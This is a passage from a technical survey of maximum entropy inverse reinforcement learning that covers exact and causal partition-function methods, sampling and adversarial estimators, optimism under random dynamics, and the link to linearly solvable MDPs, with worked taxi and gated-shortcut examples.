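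The proof uses a process in which the starting state and every next state are uniformly random, whatever the agent does. If there are two states, with rewards 0 and −1, the forward simulation puts the agent in each state half the time, regardless of the reward. In the 2008 formula, however, a trajectory's probability grows with its reward, so the better state is more likely, with an exact marginal probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 percent.

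An agent that cannot influence a coin toss will spend half its time in each state, so the forward simulation describes the real agent better than the exact marginal does. The proof shows that the formula and the algorithm disagree. Snoswell and colleagues resolve this by changing the algorithm, while the causal version changes the formula.

Besides chance, the 2008 forward pass introduces error because it uses the same action probabilities at every time step, while the exact ones depend on how many steps remain.

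### Experiments with the exact algorithm

Snoswell and colleagues first tested whether their algorithm recovers a known reward. They used three standard test problems: Taxi (500 states, 6 actions), FrozenLake (16 states, 4 actions) and NChain (10 states, 2 actions). Actions have deterministic outcomes in Taxi and random outcomes in the other two. For each problem, they computed an optimal policy, sampled demonstrations from it and fitted a reward to them. They then found the best policy for the fitted reward and measured how much less value it achieves under the true reward than the optimal policy does, summed over all starting states. This "inverse learning error" is zero when the fitted reward leads to behaviour as good as the original.

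Over 50 repetitions, the error fell as the number of demonstrations grew. On FrozenLake, where even an optimal player reaches the goal in only about 82 percent of games, it levelled off above zero. The error vanished when Snoswell and colleagues kept only the successful games as demonstrations. This fits the model, because conditioning on optimality discards unlucky trajectories as well as badly chosen ones. The remaining error therefore probably comes from how the model treats chance, not from the computation of Z.

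A second experiment compared the algorithms on FrozenLake with 50 unfiltered demonstrations, again repeated 50 times. The inverse learning error was 55.2 for the exact algorithm, 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm and 596.7 for the 2010 revision. The log-likelihoods of the demonstrations were −133, −336 and −365, in the same order. The inverse learning error is the more informative measure, because the exact algorithm is designed to maximise the log-likelihood. Both results come from a single very small problem with random outcomes, where the algorithms should differ most.

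The largest test used taxi data from Porto, Portugal, where 442 taxis recorded more than 1.7 million GPS traces in 2013 and 2014. Snoswell and colleagues matched the traces to a road map with 292,604 road segments as states and 594,933 turns as actions. They removed trips that were incomplete, very short, circular or far from the city, which left 19,359 trips. After excluding trips of more than 400 segments, they trained on 13,551 and tested on 5,808. The reward's 14 features recorded the distance driven on roads of each type, speed limit, number of lanes and toll status. Training took about eight hours on a 24-core machine.

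| Method | Median share of distance matching the driver's route | Median difference in features |
|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm | 64.3% | 0.840 km |
| Shortest path | 50.5% | 0.995 km |
| 2008 algorithm | 31.4% | 178 km |
| Random reward weights | 27.1% | 220 km |

The exact algorithm clearly beats the shortest path at predicting routes, but the result for the 2008 algorithm is harder to interpret. No trip in the filtered data was longer than 29 km, so a difference of 178 km means that the typical predicted route was a very long detour. Yet Ziebart and colleagues' model had beaten its competitors in Pittsburgh, where separate destinations, a fixed penalty per road segment and a restricted set of routes all discouraged detours. Random outcomes cannot explain the failure in Porto, because the dynamics there are deterministic. The inexact marginals may have caused it, but so may the lack of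 the safeguards used in Pittsburgh.

Snoswell and colleagues also use partition functions to predict where an unfinished trip is going. If a driver has travelled from A to B, then by Bayes' theorem the probability of destination G is proportional to its prior probability times the partition function for trips from B to G, divided by the one for trips from A to G. A destination becomes more probable if the driver has made good progress towards it.

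### Continuous problems and the Laplace approximation

Storing the messages requires a table with one entry per state. Dividing each of six continuous measurements, such as a robot's joint angles, into 100 intervals would produce a trillion entries. An exact solution still exists when the dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise and the reward is quadratic, because the soft value is then also quadratic and the integral over actions has a closed form.

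*Exact Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control for Modeling Human Attention Switching* (Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues, 2016) extends this case to a driver who must steer while attending to a second task. The driver's uncertainty about the car's position would normally add another continuous quantity. In this model, however, a glance at the road reveals the position exactly, so the number of steps since the last glance determines the uncertainty. The paper uses the causal version of the method, which averages over the noise instead of conditioning it on optimality.

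For general rewards, Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, approximated Z near each demonstration. They assumed deterministic dynamics, so the starting state and the action sequence u determine the total reward R(u). Let g be the gradient of R at the demonstrated actions and H the matrix of second derivatives. Replacing R by its second-order Taylor expansion turns exp(R) into a Gaussian curve, whose integral is known:

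Z ≈ exp(R(u)) · exp(−½ gᵀH⁻¹g) · (2π)^{d/2} · |−H|^{−1/2},

where d is the number of action coordinates in the whole sequence. This is the Laplace approximation. When we subtract log Z from the demonstration's reward, R(u) cancels:

log p(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π.

Near a peak, H is negative definite, so the first term penalises any slope at the demonstration, while the second favours a sharp peak. Fitting therefore favours a reward under which the demonstrated actions are close to a sharp local maximum. Solving the linear system involving H takes time cubic in the path length. Levine and Koltun reduce this to linear time by linearising the dynamics around the demonstration.

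The approximation leaves out trajectories far from the demonstration. For a driver who takes a bridge, the estimate of Z includes slightly different ways of crossing the bridge but not the tunnel, so it is a poor estimate of the global Z if the tunnel is also attractive. Levine and Koltun see this as an advantage because a demonstration then only needs to be locally optimal, as when a skilled driver executes every turn perfectly but chooses a poor route.

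The formula can fail if the demonstration lies in a valley of the current reward, because the logarithm of the determinant may be undefined there. Levine and Koltun therefore add an artificial feature that initially makes every demonstration look like a peak, and gradually reduce its weight to zero.

### Importance sampling with a learned policy

A different approach is to estimate Z from sampled trajectories. For any distribution q(τ) that can produce every trajectory with positive weight,

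Z(φ) = E_{τ∼q}[ p(τ) exp(R_φ(τ)) / q(τ) ].

The average of this ratio over N samples is an unbiased estimate Ẑ of Z. If a policy π generates the samples by acting in the real system, the initial-state and dynamics probabilities appear in both p(τ) and q(τ) and cancel. The ratio then reduces to the product over time steps of p(a_t | s_t) exp(r_φ(s_t, a_t)) / π(a_t | s_t). We can therefore estimate Z without knowing the dynamics, as long as we can run the policy.

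The choice of q determines how noisy the estimate is. In the two-route example, sampling from the action prior gives the bridge a weight of 1 and the tunnel a weight of 0.25, which are their fitted optimality likelihoods. These average to the correct value of 0.625. Sampling from the posterior, which splits the trips 80 to 20, gives the bridge a weight of 0.5/0.8 and the tunnel a weight of 0.125/0.2. Both weights equal 0.625, so a single sample gives the exact answer.

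The posterior is thus the ideal sampling distribution, but sampling from it requires solving the control problem for the current reward. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, approaches the posterior gradually. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* describes the algorithm as alternating between two updates. One improves the reward using the current estimate of Z, and the other moves q towards the posterior by training the sampling policy to obtain high reward while keeping high entropy.

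### Why the estimated likelihood is too high

The objective contains log Z, and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is not itself unbiased. The logarithm is concave, so Jensen's inequality gives

E[log Ẑ] ≤ log E[Ẑ] = log Z(φ).

The objective subtracts this term. The estimated log-likelihood of the demonstrations is therefore too high on average, unless Ẑ has no variance. A Taylor expansion shows that the excess is roughly Var(Ẑ)/(2Z²), which shrinks in proportion to 1/N for independent samples. In the two-route example, with samples from the action prior, log Z is −0.470 and we can calculate the bias exactly:

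| Samples N | Average of Ẑ | Average of log Ẑ | Excess in the estimated log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | −0.693 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.625 | −0.582 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.625 | −0.521 | 0.051 |

With one sample, the average of log Ẑ is E_q[R_φ(τ) + log p(τ) − log q(τ)]. This is the computable variational lower bound on log Z that Levine derives from the same inequality. The excess in the first row is the KL divergence from q to the posterior. Training the sampling policy in guided cost learning raises this bound and therefore reduces the bias.

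The bias matters because it varies with the reward parameters φ, and learning maximises the biased estimate. Suppose the sampling policy takes the tunnel once in 1,000 trips. About 90 percent of batches of 100 samples then contain no tunnel trip. In such a batch, raising the tunnel's reward improves the score of the demonstrations that use the tunnel and leaves Ẑ unchanged, so the tunnel's reward keeps rising until a tunnel trip appears among the samples.

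Guided cost learning reduces this problem by adding the demonstrations to the samples. Half of the combined set comes from the demonstrations and half from the policy, and the denominator of each weight is the average of the two densities. Since learning gives the demonstrations high reward, the combined set covers the trajectories that contribute most to Z. The density of the demonstrations is unknown, so the algorithm uses a rough estimate, such as the current model.

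### Estimating Z with a discriminator

Generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images and other data, train two models against each other. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given item comes from the real data. If the real data have density p_D(τ), the generator has density q(τ), and real and generated items are equally common, the best possible discriminator is p_D(τ) / (p_D(τ) + q(τ)).

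In inverse reinforcement learning the generator is a policy, so q(τ) is computable. The 2016 paper on the connection replaces the unknown p_D(τ) with the maximum entropy model. In the notation used here,

D(τ) = p(τ) exp(R_φ(τ))/Z / ( p(τ) exp(R_φ(τ))/Z + q(τ) ).

The log-odds of this discriminator are R_φ(τ) + log p(τ) − log q(τ) − log Z. The discriminator is thus a logistic classifier with constant term −log Z, so one can learn log Z as a parameter along with the reward.

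To see what value it takes, set the derivative of the classification loss with respect to log Z to zero. The result is that D must average one half over the equal mixture of demonstrations and samples. Rearranging this condition gives

Z = E_mixture[ p(τ) exp(R_φ(τ)) / ( ½ p(τ) exp(R_φ(τ))/Z + ½ q(τ) ) ],

which is the importance-sampling estimate from guided cost learning, with the current model as the estimate of the demonstrations' density. In the two-route example with an evenly split policy, Z = 0.625 gives D = 0.615 for the bridge and 0.286 for the tunnel. The mixture contains 65 percent bridge trips and 35 percent tunnel trips, and the average of D is indeed 0.5. At this value of Z, the derivative of the discriminator's loss with respect to the reward parameters also matches that of the maximum entropy objective. The adversarial method and guided cost learning are therefore the same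 algorithm in different notation.

Whole trajectories make noisy training examples, because small differences at each step multiply. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine proposed in 2017, classifies single steps instead. Lin and colleagues give its discriminator as exp(r_φ(s, a)) / (exp(r_φ(s, a)) + π(a | s)), which no longer contains Z. When the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so exp(r_φ(s, a)) equals π(a | s). These probabilities sum to one in every state, so the learned function includes a separate normalising constant for each state.

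This form therefore learns the logarithm of the expert's policy. With a uniform action prior, this logarithm equals the soft value of the action minus the soft value of the state, up to a constant. Lin and colleagues cite a result that the method can recover the true reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state. This requires a discriminator that represents the reward and value terms separately.

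### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent work such as *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still starts from the exact sum, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* fits its weights with the classic difference of feature counts. Larger applications use sampling. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* estimates the model's feature averages from samples and alternates between reward and policy updates, as guided cost learning did. Lin and colleagues use the adversarial method, with an added hidden variable that identifies the operating mode, to learn controllers for a chemical reactor and a bioreactor from historical operating data.

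For language models, Wu and colleagues reject forward and backward messages because the sets of states and actions are enormous. Also, because the state is the whole text so far, two different texts never reach the same state, so the messages can't reuse computation for shared futures. Their *rePIRL* method instead weights each sampled text by exp(R_φ(τ))/π(τ), computing the weights as logarithms and normalising them within each batch. The policy update includes an entropy bonus, partly to prevent the model from collapsing onto a single answer.

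Importance sampling is difficult with long texts. If the model gives two 1,000-token texts with equal reward average log probabilities of −0.30 and −0.31 per token, their log weights differ by 10, so the second text counts about 22,000 times as much as the first. A single text can then dominate the batch. Normalising the weights does not prevent this, because it leaves their ratio unchanged.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) reports a more favourable result for small samples, although its task is not inverse reinforcement learning. It trains a language model towards a target distribution proportional to the base model's probability of an answer multiplied by a score, which requires a partition function for each problem. Estimating the partition function from 128 samples per problem showed no clear advantage over using 4. However, the score is not learned, so training cannot raise it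 on answers that the sampler misses.

One can also avoid estimating Z. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) considers rewards that depend only on an unknown goal g. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given a demonstration τ is proportional to p(g) exp(R_g(τ) − log Z_g), so comparing goals requires a partition function for each one. Because partition functions are difficult to estimate, the method trains a model to approximate the goal probabilities directly from the demonstration.

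## What goes wrong when outcomes are partly random, and what does the variational version change?

A driver can take the main road to a hotel, for a reward of −1, or try a shortcut with a gate that the driver can't control. One time in ten the gate is open and the reward is 0. Otherwise the driver has to turn back, and the reward is −4. The shortcut's average reward is −3.6, which is worse than the main road's.

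In the graphical model, choosing a road is the first step and has no reward. It leads to one of three states (main road, gate open, gate closed), and the reward of the second step depends only on that state. Suppose 10,000 taxis each choose a road by a coin toss, and we keep each trip with probability exp(r), as in the earlier simulation.

| Trip | Number | Chance of keeping it | Kept | Share of kept trips |
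|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 5,000 | 0.368 | 1,839 | 76.0% |
| Shortcut, gate open | 500 | 1 | 500 | 20.6% |
| Shortcut, gate closed | 4,500 | 0.018 | 82 | 3.4% |

The driver took the shortcut on 24.0 percent of the kept trips, and the gate was open on 86 percent of those shortcut trips. Conditioning on optimality changed the driver's choices, as intended, but it also changed how often the gate was open.

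### How conditioning changes the dynamics

Bayes' rule gives the transition probabilities of the exact posterior:

p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, O_{1:T} = 1) = p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) β_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) / Σ_{s'} p(s' | s_t, a_t) β_{t+1}(s').

In the posterior, each possible next state gains or loses probability according to how likely optimality is from there. With deterministic dynamics there is only one possible next state, so its probability cannot change. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) notes that with random dynamics, the posterior favours trajectories on which chance delivers the goal, even if the agent has little control over it. If the starting state is random, its distribution shifts in the same way.

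No policy can produce such a posterior in the real world. The shortcut is open 10 percent of the time whatever the driver does, so a driver who tries it on 24 percent of trips will find the gate closed on most of them. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) states more generally that the maximum entropy distribution over whole paths may not factor into a policy and the true dynamics.

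The same effect appears in the backward recursion. With V = log β, as before, the value of an action is

Q_t(s, a) = r_φ(s, a) + log E[exp V_{t+1}(s')],

where the expectation is over next states. An ordinary planner would use E[V_{t+1}(s')]. By Jensen's inequality, log E[exp V] is never smaller than E[V], and the two are equal only if all possible next states have the same value. For the shortcut, log E[exp V] is −2.15, compared with an average of −3.6.

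Levine calls these values optimistic because one very good outcome can dominate the sum even when other likely outcomes are terrible. If the reward for a closed gate were −1,000,000 instead of −4, the shortcut's value would fall only from −2.15 to −2.30, because the open gate alone contributes 0.1 to the message β, and log 0.1 is −2.30. For the same reason, the conditioned driver uses the shortcut on at least 0.1/(0.1 + 0.368), or 21.4 percent, of trips, however bad the closed gate is.

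Levine's explanation is that the model lets the agent control the dynamics as well as its actions, at a price for departing from the true dynamics. A standard identity makes this precise:

log E_p[exp V] = max_{p̃} { E_{p̃}[V] − D(p̃‖p) },

where p̃ ranges over all distributions of the next state. In the example, the best p̃ opens the gate 86 percent of the time. This raises the average reward of the shortcut to −0.57 and incurs a divergence of 1.58, which together give −2.15. Gleave and Toyer describe the price as a "log cost". An event with probability 0.1 costs 2.3 units of reward, which is a bargain if it avoids a large enough loss.

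Larger rewards make the problem worse. When the dynamics are deterministic, lowering the temperature α, or equivalently scaling up every reward by the same factor, brings the model closer to conventional planning. But in this example, multiplying the rewards by four makes the conditioned driver take the shortcut on 85 percent of trips, and that share approaches 100 percent as the rewards grow further. The exact posterior's behavior then approaches that of a planner that assumes the best possible outcome.

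*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from people, includes a test for this fault. In its RiskyPath task, an agent can reach a goal safely in two steps or try to reach it in one. The risky action has equal chances of leading to the goal, which has reward 1, and to a state with reward −100. If every step at the goal earns 1, arriving a step early multiplies the weight of a successful risky trajectory by e, and its probability of one half halves that weight, leaving it at 1.36 times the weight of the safe path. The conditioned agent therefore takes the risk 58 percent of the time, and does worse than an agent that chooses between the two paths by tossing a coin. Freire and colleagues warn that algorithms with this fault may wrongly infer from demonstrations that the reward favours the risky path.

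The 2026 textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still uses the formula. It extends the maximum entropy distribution to stochastic environments by including the dynamics in the trajectory probability, and fits the reward by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations under that distribution.

### Noisy rewards

A similar bias arises when the reward itself is noisy, even if the next state is certain. de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, work out the case in which an action's reward is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². Averaging exp(r) over the noise gives

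p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) ∝ exp(μ + σ²/2).

An action with a mean reward of −3 and a standard deviation of 2 therefore looks as good as one with a certain reward of −1, so the agent seeks out noisy rewards. Making the optimality variable depend on the mean reward fixes this. In practice, that means using a model's prediction of the average reward instead of a sampled reward.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

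Random transitions need a similar remedy, which is to average over chance before taking the exponential. Levine derives it by approximating the exact posterior with a distribution that a policy could produce in the real world:

q(τ) = p(s_1) ∏_t π(a_t | s_t) p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

The starting probabilities and the dynamics are the true ones, and only the policy π is free. The variational lower bound on log Z(φ), which holds for any sampling distribution, then simplifies:

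log Z(φ) ≥ E_q[log p(τ) + R_φ(τ) − log q(τ)] = E_q[R_φ(τ) − Σ_t log(π(a_t | s_t) / p(a_t | s_t))].

The starting probabilities and dynamics cancel, as they do in importance sampling. This leaves the expected reward under the real dynamics minus the KL divergence of the policy from the action prior. With a uniform prior, this equals the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, up to a constant.

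We can find the best policy by working backwards. At the last step it maximises Σ_a π(a | s)[r_φ(s, a) − log(π(a | s)/p(a | s))]. The solution makes π(a | s) proportional to p(a | s) exp(r_φ(s, a)), and the maximum is the logarithm of the normalising constant, V_T(s). One step earlier, the policy can affect the future only through its choice of action, so each action contributes the expected value of V_T at the next state. Repeating the argument gives

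Q_t(s, a) = r_φ(s, a) + E[V_{t+1}(s')],

V_t(s) = log Σ_a p(a | s) exp(Q_t(s, a)),

π_t(a | s) = p(a | s) exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)).

This is the causal version of the model. It keeps the soft maximum over the agent's actions but takes a plain average over outcomes, which the agent does not choose. From here on, Q and V denote these causal values, and log β denotes the exact ones. The two are the same when the dynamics are deterministic.

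For the driver, the causal values are −1 for the main road and −3.6 for the shortcut. The driver therefore takes the shortcut 6.9 percent of the time, compared with 24.0 percent under exact conditioning. If we multiply all rewards by four, the causal driver takes it about once in 33,000 trips.

De Vries and colleagues use the same objective and show that its best policy earns at least as much expected reward as the action prior. The action prior has zero divergence from itself, so its score equals its expected reward. The best policy's expected reward minus its divergence is at least that high, so its expected reward is too. Exact conditioning doesn't guarantee this, as RiskyPath shows.

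A more flexible approximating distribution would bring the optimism back here, although in most uses of variational inference it is an improvement because it brings the bound closer to log Z. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) adopts Levine's restriction for a model that plans while learning its environment, and notes that a common factorised approximation without this restriction would bias the transitions towards high-value states. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes imposing the restriction as converting an inference problem into a control problem. The best policy in the causal version is as close to the exact posterior as an agent can get by changing only its actions, so more computation will not close the remaining gap.

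### The same policy from causal entropy

Ziebart and colleagues had reached this policy in 2010 without optimality variables, by changing which entropy the method maximises. The causal entropy of actions given states is

H(A‖S) = Σ_t H(A_t | S_t),

the sum of the agent's uncertainty about each action, given what it knows when it acts. Gleave and Toyer compare it with the ordinary entropy of the whole trajectory, which also includes the entropy of the transitions. Maximising the ordinary entropy would reward actions merely for having unpredictable outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this extra term "bonus entropy".

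Conditioning on the full sequence of states would not work either, because the sequence includes states the agent has not yet seen. In the example, the second state reveals which road the driver took, so the entropy of the driver's action given all the states is zero, even if the driver chose by tossing a coin.

The bonus for unpredictable outcomes and the optimism of the exact posterior are separate faults. Snoswell and colleagues' derivation avoids the bonus because it minimises divergence from the true dynamics instead of maximising entropy, but its solution is still optimistic and opens the gate too often.

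Maximising causal entropy while matching the demonstrator's feature totals gives the recursion for Q and V above, with the feature weights as Lagrange multipliers. Gleave and Toyer's learning algorithm uses the same difference in average features as before, and finds the policy's averages by simulating the policy forwards in the true dynamics. Snoswell and colleagues found this simulation inexact for the 2008 model, but it is correct in the causal version as long as the backward pass uses E[V].

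### The bound points the other way in learning

The conditional objective for learning a reward is the mean reward of the demonstrations minus log Z(φ). The causal version replaces log Z(φ) with its lower bound, which at the best policy equals E[V_1(s_1)], the average soft value of the starting states. The new objective is

L_c(φ) = (1/N) Σ_i R_φ(τ_i) − E[V_1(s_1)] + constant.

Since L_c subtracts something smaller than log Z, it is never less than the original objective L. It is an upper bound on the original log-likelihood, and the gap is the KL divergence from the causal trajectory distribution to the exact posterior:

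L_c(φ) − L(φ) = log Z(φ) − E[V_1(s_1)] = D(q‖p(τ | O_{1:T} = 1; φ)).

In the example, log Z is −1.418 and V_1 is −1.621, so the gap is 0.203.

The usual justification for variational learning depends on the direction of the bound. When people train a model with hidden variables, they maximise a lower bound on the likelihood of the data, so the likelihood is always at least as high as the bound. Maximising an upper bound such as L_c gives no such assurance, because a change in φ may raise L_c only by widening the gap, while the original likelihood falls.

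Levine writes that causal learning "corresponds to optimizing the variational lower bound with respect to the reward parameters". Here, "optimizing" means maximising the demonstrations' reward minus the lower bound on log p(O_{1:T} = 1). For a fixed reward, the policy is chosen to make the bound as high as possible. The reward parameters are then adjusted to keep the bound low relative to the demonstrations' reward. Maximising the bound alone over φ would give the trivial answer found earlier, a reward of zero everywhere.

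### An exact likelihood for a different demonstrator

The causal objective has a better justification than its relation to the original likelihood. Take the logarithm of the causal policy at each step of a demonstration:

log π_t(a_t | s_t) = log p(a_t | s_t) + r_φ(s_t, a_t) + E[V_{t+1}(s') | s_t, a_t] − V_t(s_t).

When we sum over the steps, the soft values would cancel if each expected value equalled the value of the state that actually followed. With random outcomes they differ, which leaves an extra term:

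Σ_t log π_t(a_t | s_t) = Σ_t log p(a_t | s_t) + R_φ(τ) − V_1(s_1) + Σ_{t<T} { E[V_{t+1}(s') | s_t, a_t] − V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) }.

Each term in the last sum is negative when the next state turns out better than expected and positive when it turns out worse. If the demonstrator acts in the true dynamics, these terms average to zero, whatever policy the demonstrator follows. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions under the causal policy therefore equals, up to a constant, the causal objective L_c, which is the mean reward minus E[V_1(s_1)].

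L_c is therefore an exact likelihood in expectation, but for a different model of the demonstrator, in which actions are chosen from the causal policy and states change according to the true dynamics. Adding the log probabilities of the transitions, which do not depend on φ, gives the log likelihood of the whole trajectory.

For any reward, and any demonstrator acting in the true dynamics, the causal model gives the demonstrations a higher average log probability than the exact posterior does. The difference equals the KL divergence above, and it arises because the exact posterior assigns probability to runs of luck that the data do not contain.

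Gleave and Toyer caution that the cancellation fails for a finite sample, whose outcomes need not match the true probabilities, though it is a reasonable approximation for large datasets. Suppose a record of 1,000 trips contains 69 uses of the shortcut, and the gate was open on 10 of them instead of the expected 7. If only the reward for a closed gate is unknown, maximising the action likelihood uses the 69 choices and estimates that reward as −4.00. Matching feature totals, which maximises L_c, uses the 59 closures and estimates it as −4.06. The action likelihood seems better in principle, because luck after the choice carries no information about what the driver wanted. L_c has the practical advantage of being concave when the reward is linear in φ. The variational bound for a fixed policy is then also linear in φ, so its maximum over policies is convex, and subtracting that maximum leaves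 a concave objective. In a finite sample, the luck terms in the action likelihood can make it non-concave.

Economists have long used the same likelihood. In a dynamic discrete choice model, people maximise expected utility, but each option also has a random component that the researcher cannot see, such as a passenger's request to avoid a certain road. A standard test problem for these models, from 1987, is deciding when to replace a bus engine. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, explain that assuming people randomise deliberately instead leads to the same optimality equations and the same inferred rewards. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, show that maximum causal entropy and several of the economists' estimators have the same form of objective,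 policy and gradient. The causal likelihood therefore belongs to an established model of choice, but any particular driver may not follow that model.

### Fitting the cost of a closed gate

Suppose the driver follows the causal policy and the learner has unlimited data. The driver takes the main road on 93.1 percent of trips, takes the shortcut and finds the gate open on 0.7 percent, and takes the shortcut and finds it closed on 6.2 percent. The learner is given the rewards for the main road (−1) and the open gate (0) and has to infer the reward x for a closed gate. The true value of x is −4.

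The causal action likelihood recovers the true value, x = −4, because the predicted share of shortcut trips, exp(0.9x) / (exp(−1) + exp(0.9x)), equals 6.9 percent only at that value.

Using the exact trajectory likelihood, we maximise 0.062x − log(exp(−1) + 0.1 + 0.9 exp(x)), dropping constants. The derivative is zero when the model matches the share of trips that meet a closed gate, which gives x = −3.37. But the fitted model predicts an open gate on 20 percent of all trips, compared with 0.7 percent in the data. It cannot reduce this figure by much, because the reward for an open gate is fixed at 0 and x affects the open-gate share only through the normalising constant.

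The exact action likelihood includes only the probabilities of the driver's choices under the exact policy, p(a_t | s_t, O_{1:T} = 1). Levine's per-action formula gives this likelihood if we compute the policy by exact inference. Here, the exact model takes the shortcut on at least 21.4 percent of trips however low x is, while the driver takes it on 6.9 percent. Lowering x therefore always improves the fit a little, so there is no finite solution.

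If the learner must also infer the reward for an open gate, the exact trajectory likelihood fits the data perfectly with a reward of −3.6 for both outcomes. The gate is open on exactly 10 percent of shortcut trips in the data. Under the exact model, a preference for one outcome would make that outcome more frequent, so the fitted rewards wrongly imply that the driver does not care whether the gate is open. The causal model avoids this error, but it cannot identify the two rewards separately from this one choice, because any pair that averages −3.6 over shortcut trips fits equally well. To separate them, the learner would need data on choices between bets with different odds.

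### When the exact model may be right

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference. That is fair if the goal is to plan well when the agent can't control random outcomes. But a model of a demonstrator should be judged by how well it fits the data, and the exact model fits some data better than the variational one does.

A demonstrator may in fact like risk, and value a bet at log E[exp V] instead of E[V]. Such a person is a risk-seeking expected-utility maximiser, and will use the shortcut on 24.0 percent of trips even though the gate is still closed nine times out of ten. The exact action likelihood is correct for this person. Fitting the causal likelihood would give a reward of −2.39 for a closed gate, because under that likelihood frequent gambling is probable only if the loss is milder.

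Alternatively, the record may contain only trips that turned out well, however the demonstrator behaved. If a taxi company started with undirected trips and deleted each with the probability used in the simulation above, the remaining trips would follow the exact posterior, and the trajectory likelihood would be correct. Snoswell and colleagues made a similar selection on FrozenLake when they kept only the successful games.

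The table compares the three methods on unlimited data from each source, with the other two rewards known.

| Source of the data | Trips using the shortcut | Gate open on those trips | Causal action likelihood | Exact trajectory likelihood | Exact action likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal demonstrator | 6.9% | 10% | −4 | −3.37 | No finite value |
| Risk-seeking demonstrator | 24.0% | 10% | −2.39 | −1.94 | −4 |
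| Undirected trips, selected by outcome | 24.0% | 86% | −2.39 | −4 | −4 |

The exact trajectory likelihood is wrong even for the risk-seeking demonstrator, because liking a gamble doesn't make the gate more likely to open. This likelihood is correct only for data in which outcomes are more favorable than the transition probabilities predict, either because someone selected the trips or because the agent can influence the transitions by giving up some reward, as in linearly solvable MDPs.

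A learner who knows the true dynamics can check for this by comparing how often the gate was open in the record with how often it is actually open. Telling a causal demonstrator from a risk-seeking one is harder, because a milder loss and a taste for risk can produce the same choices. To separate them, the learner has to observe choices between bets whose outcomes are on a known scale, such as two shortcuts with the same average reward but different spreads. A causal driver would use both equally often, while a risk-seeking driver would prefer the one with the wider spread.

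## When does this view coincide with inverse control in linearly solvable MDPs?

An agent in a linearly solvable MDP chooses the probability of each next state directly and is penalized for any departure from what would happen without control. In the gated shortcut example, such an agent could make the gate open more often. The exact posterior of the graphical model changes the gate's probability of opening in the same way. If the reward depends only on the state, the exact posterior and the linearly solvable agent are the same model, whatever the dynamics. The causal version keeps the gate's probability fixed, so its values usually agree with the linearly solvable agent's only when actions have deterministic outcomes.

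### Control as a change of transition probabilities

Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, introduced this class of problems in 2006. Each state s has a cost q(s) and passive dynamics p̄(s' | s), which describe how the state moves without control. The agent replaces p̄ with a distribution u(s' | s) of its own choice, and the step costs

q(s) + D(u(· | s) ‖ p̄(· | s)).

The divergence is infinite if u gives positive probability to a next state that is impossible under p̄, so the agent can't jump straight to its goal.

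*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the trade-off with a coin. Heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the passive coin is fair. Leaving it fair costs 0.5 on average. Forcing tails costs log 2, or 0.69, in divergence from the passive coin. The best choice is to make heads come up 27 percent of the time, for a total expected cost of 0.38.

Let v(s) be the optimal cost-to-go, which is the lowest expected total cost from s onwards. It satisfies

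v(s) = q(s) + min_u { D(u ‖ p̄) + E_u[v(s')] }.

Now define the desirability function z(s) = exp(−v(s)), and let G(s) = Σ_{s'} p̄(s' | s) z(s'). The expression in braces equals the divergence of u from p̄(s' | s) z(s') / G(s), minus log G(s). Only the divergence depends on u, and it falls to zero when

u*(s' | s) = p̄(s' | s) z(s') / G(s).

What remains is v(s) = q(s) − log G(s), or, after taking exponentials,

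z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ_{s'} p̄(s' | s) z(s').

This Bellman equation is linear in z and contains no search over actions, which gives the class its name.

### Why the backward message is the desirability function

Suppose the reward in the graphical model depends only on the state. The factor exp(r_φ(s)) then comes out of the sum over actions in the backward recursion:

β_t(s) = exp(r_φ(s)) Σ_{s'} [ Σ_a p(a | s) p(s' | s, a) ] β_{t+1}(s').

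The expression in square brackets is the probability of moving from s to s' when the agent draws its actions from the prior. If we take these averaged dynamics as the passive dynamics p̄ and set q = −r_φ, the recursion for β becomes the linear Bellman equation for a problem with T steps. The recursions for β and z both start from the value 1 after the last step, so β_t(s) = z_t(s) for every state and time. With a fixed starting state, Z(φ) = β_1(s_1), so log Z(φ) = −v_1(s_1).

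| Graphical model with state rewards | Linearly solvable MDP |
|---|---|
| Reward r_φ(s) | Negative state cost, −q(s) |
| Dynamics averaged over the action prior | Passive dynamics p̄ |
| Backward message β | Desirability z |
| log Z(φ) | Negative cost-to-go of the starting state |
| Posterior transition probabilities | Optimal transition probabilities u* |

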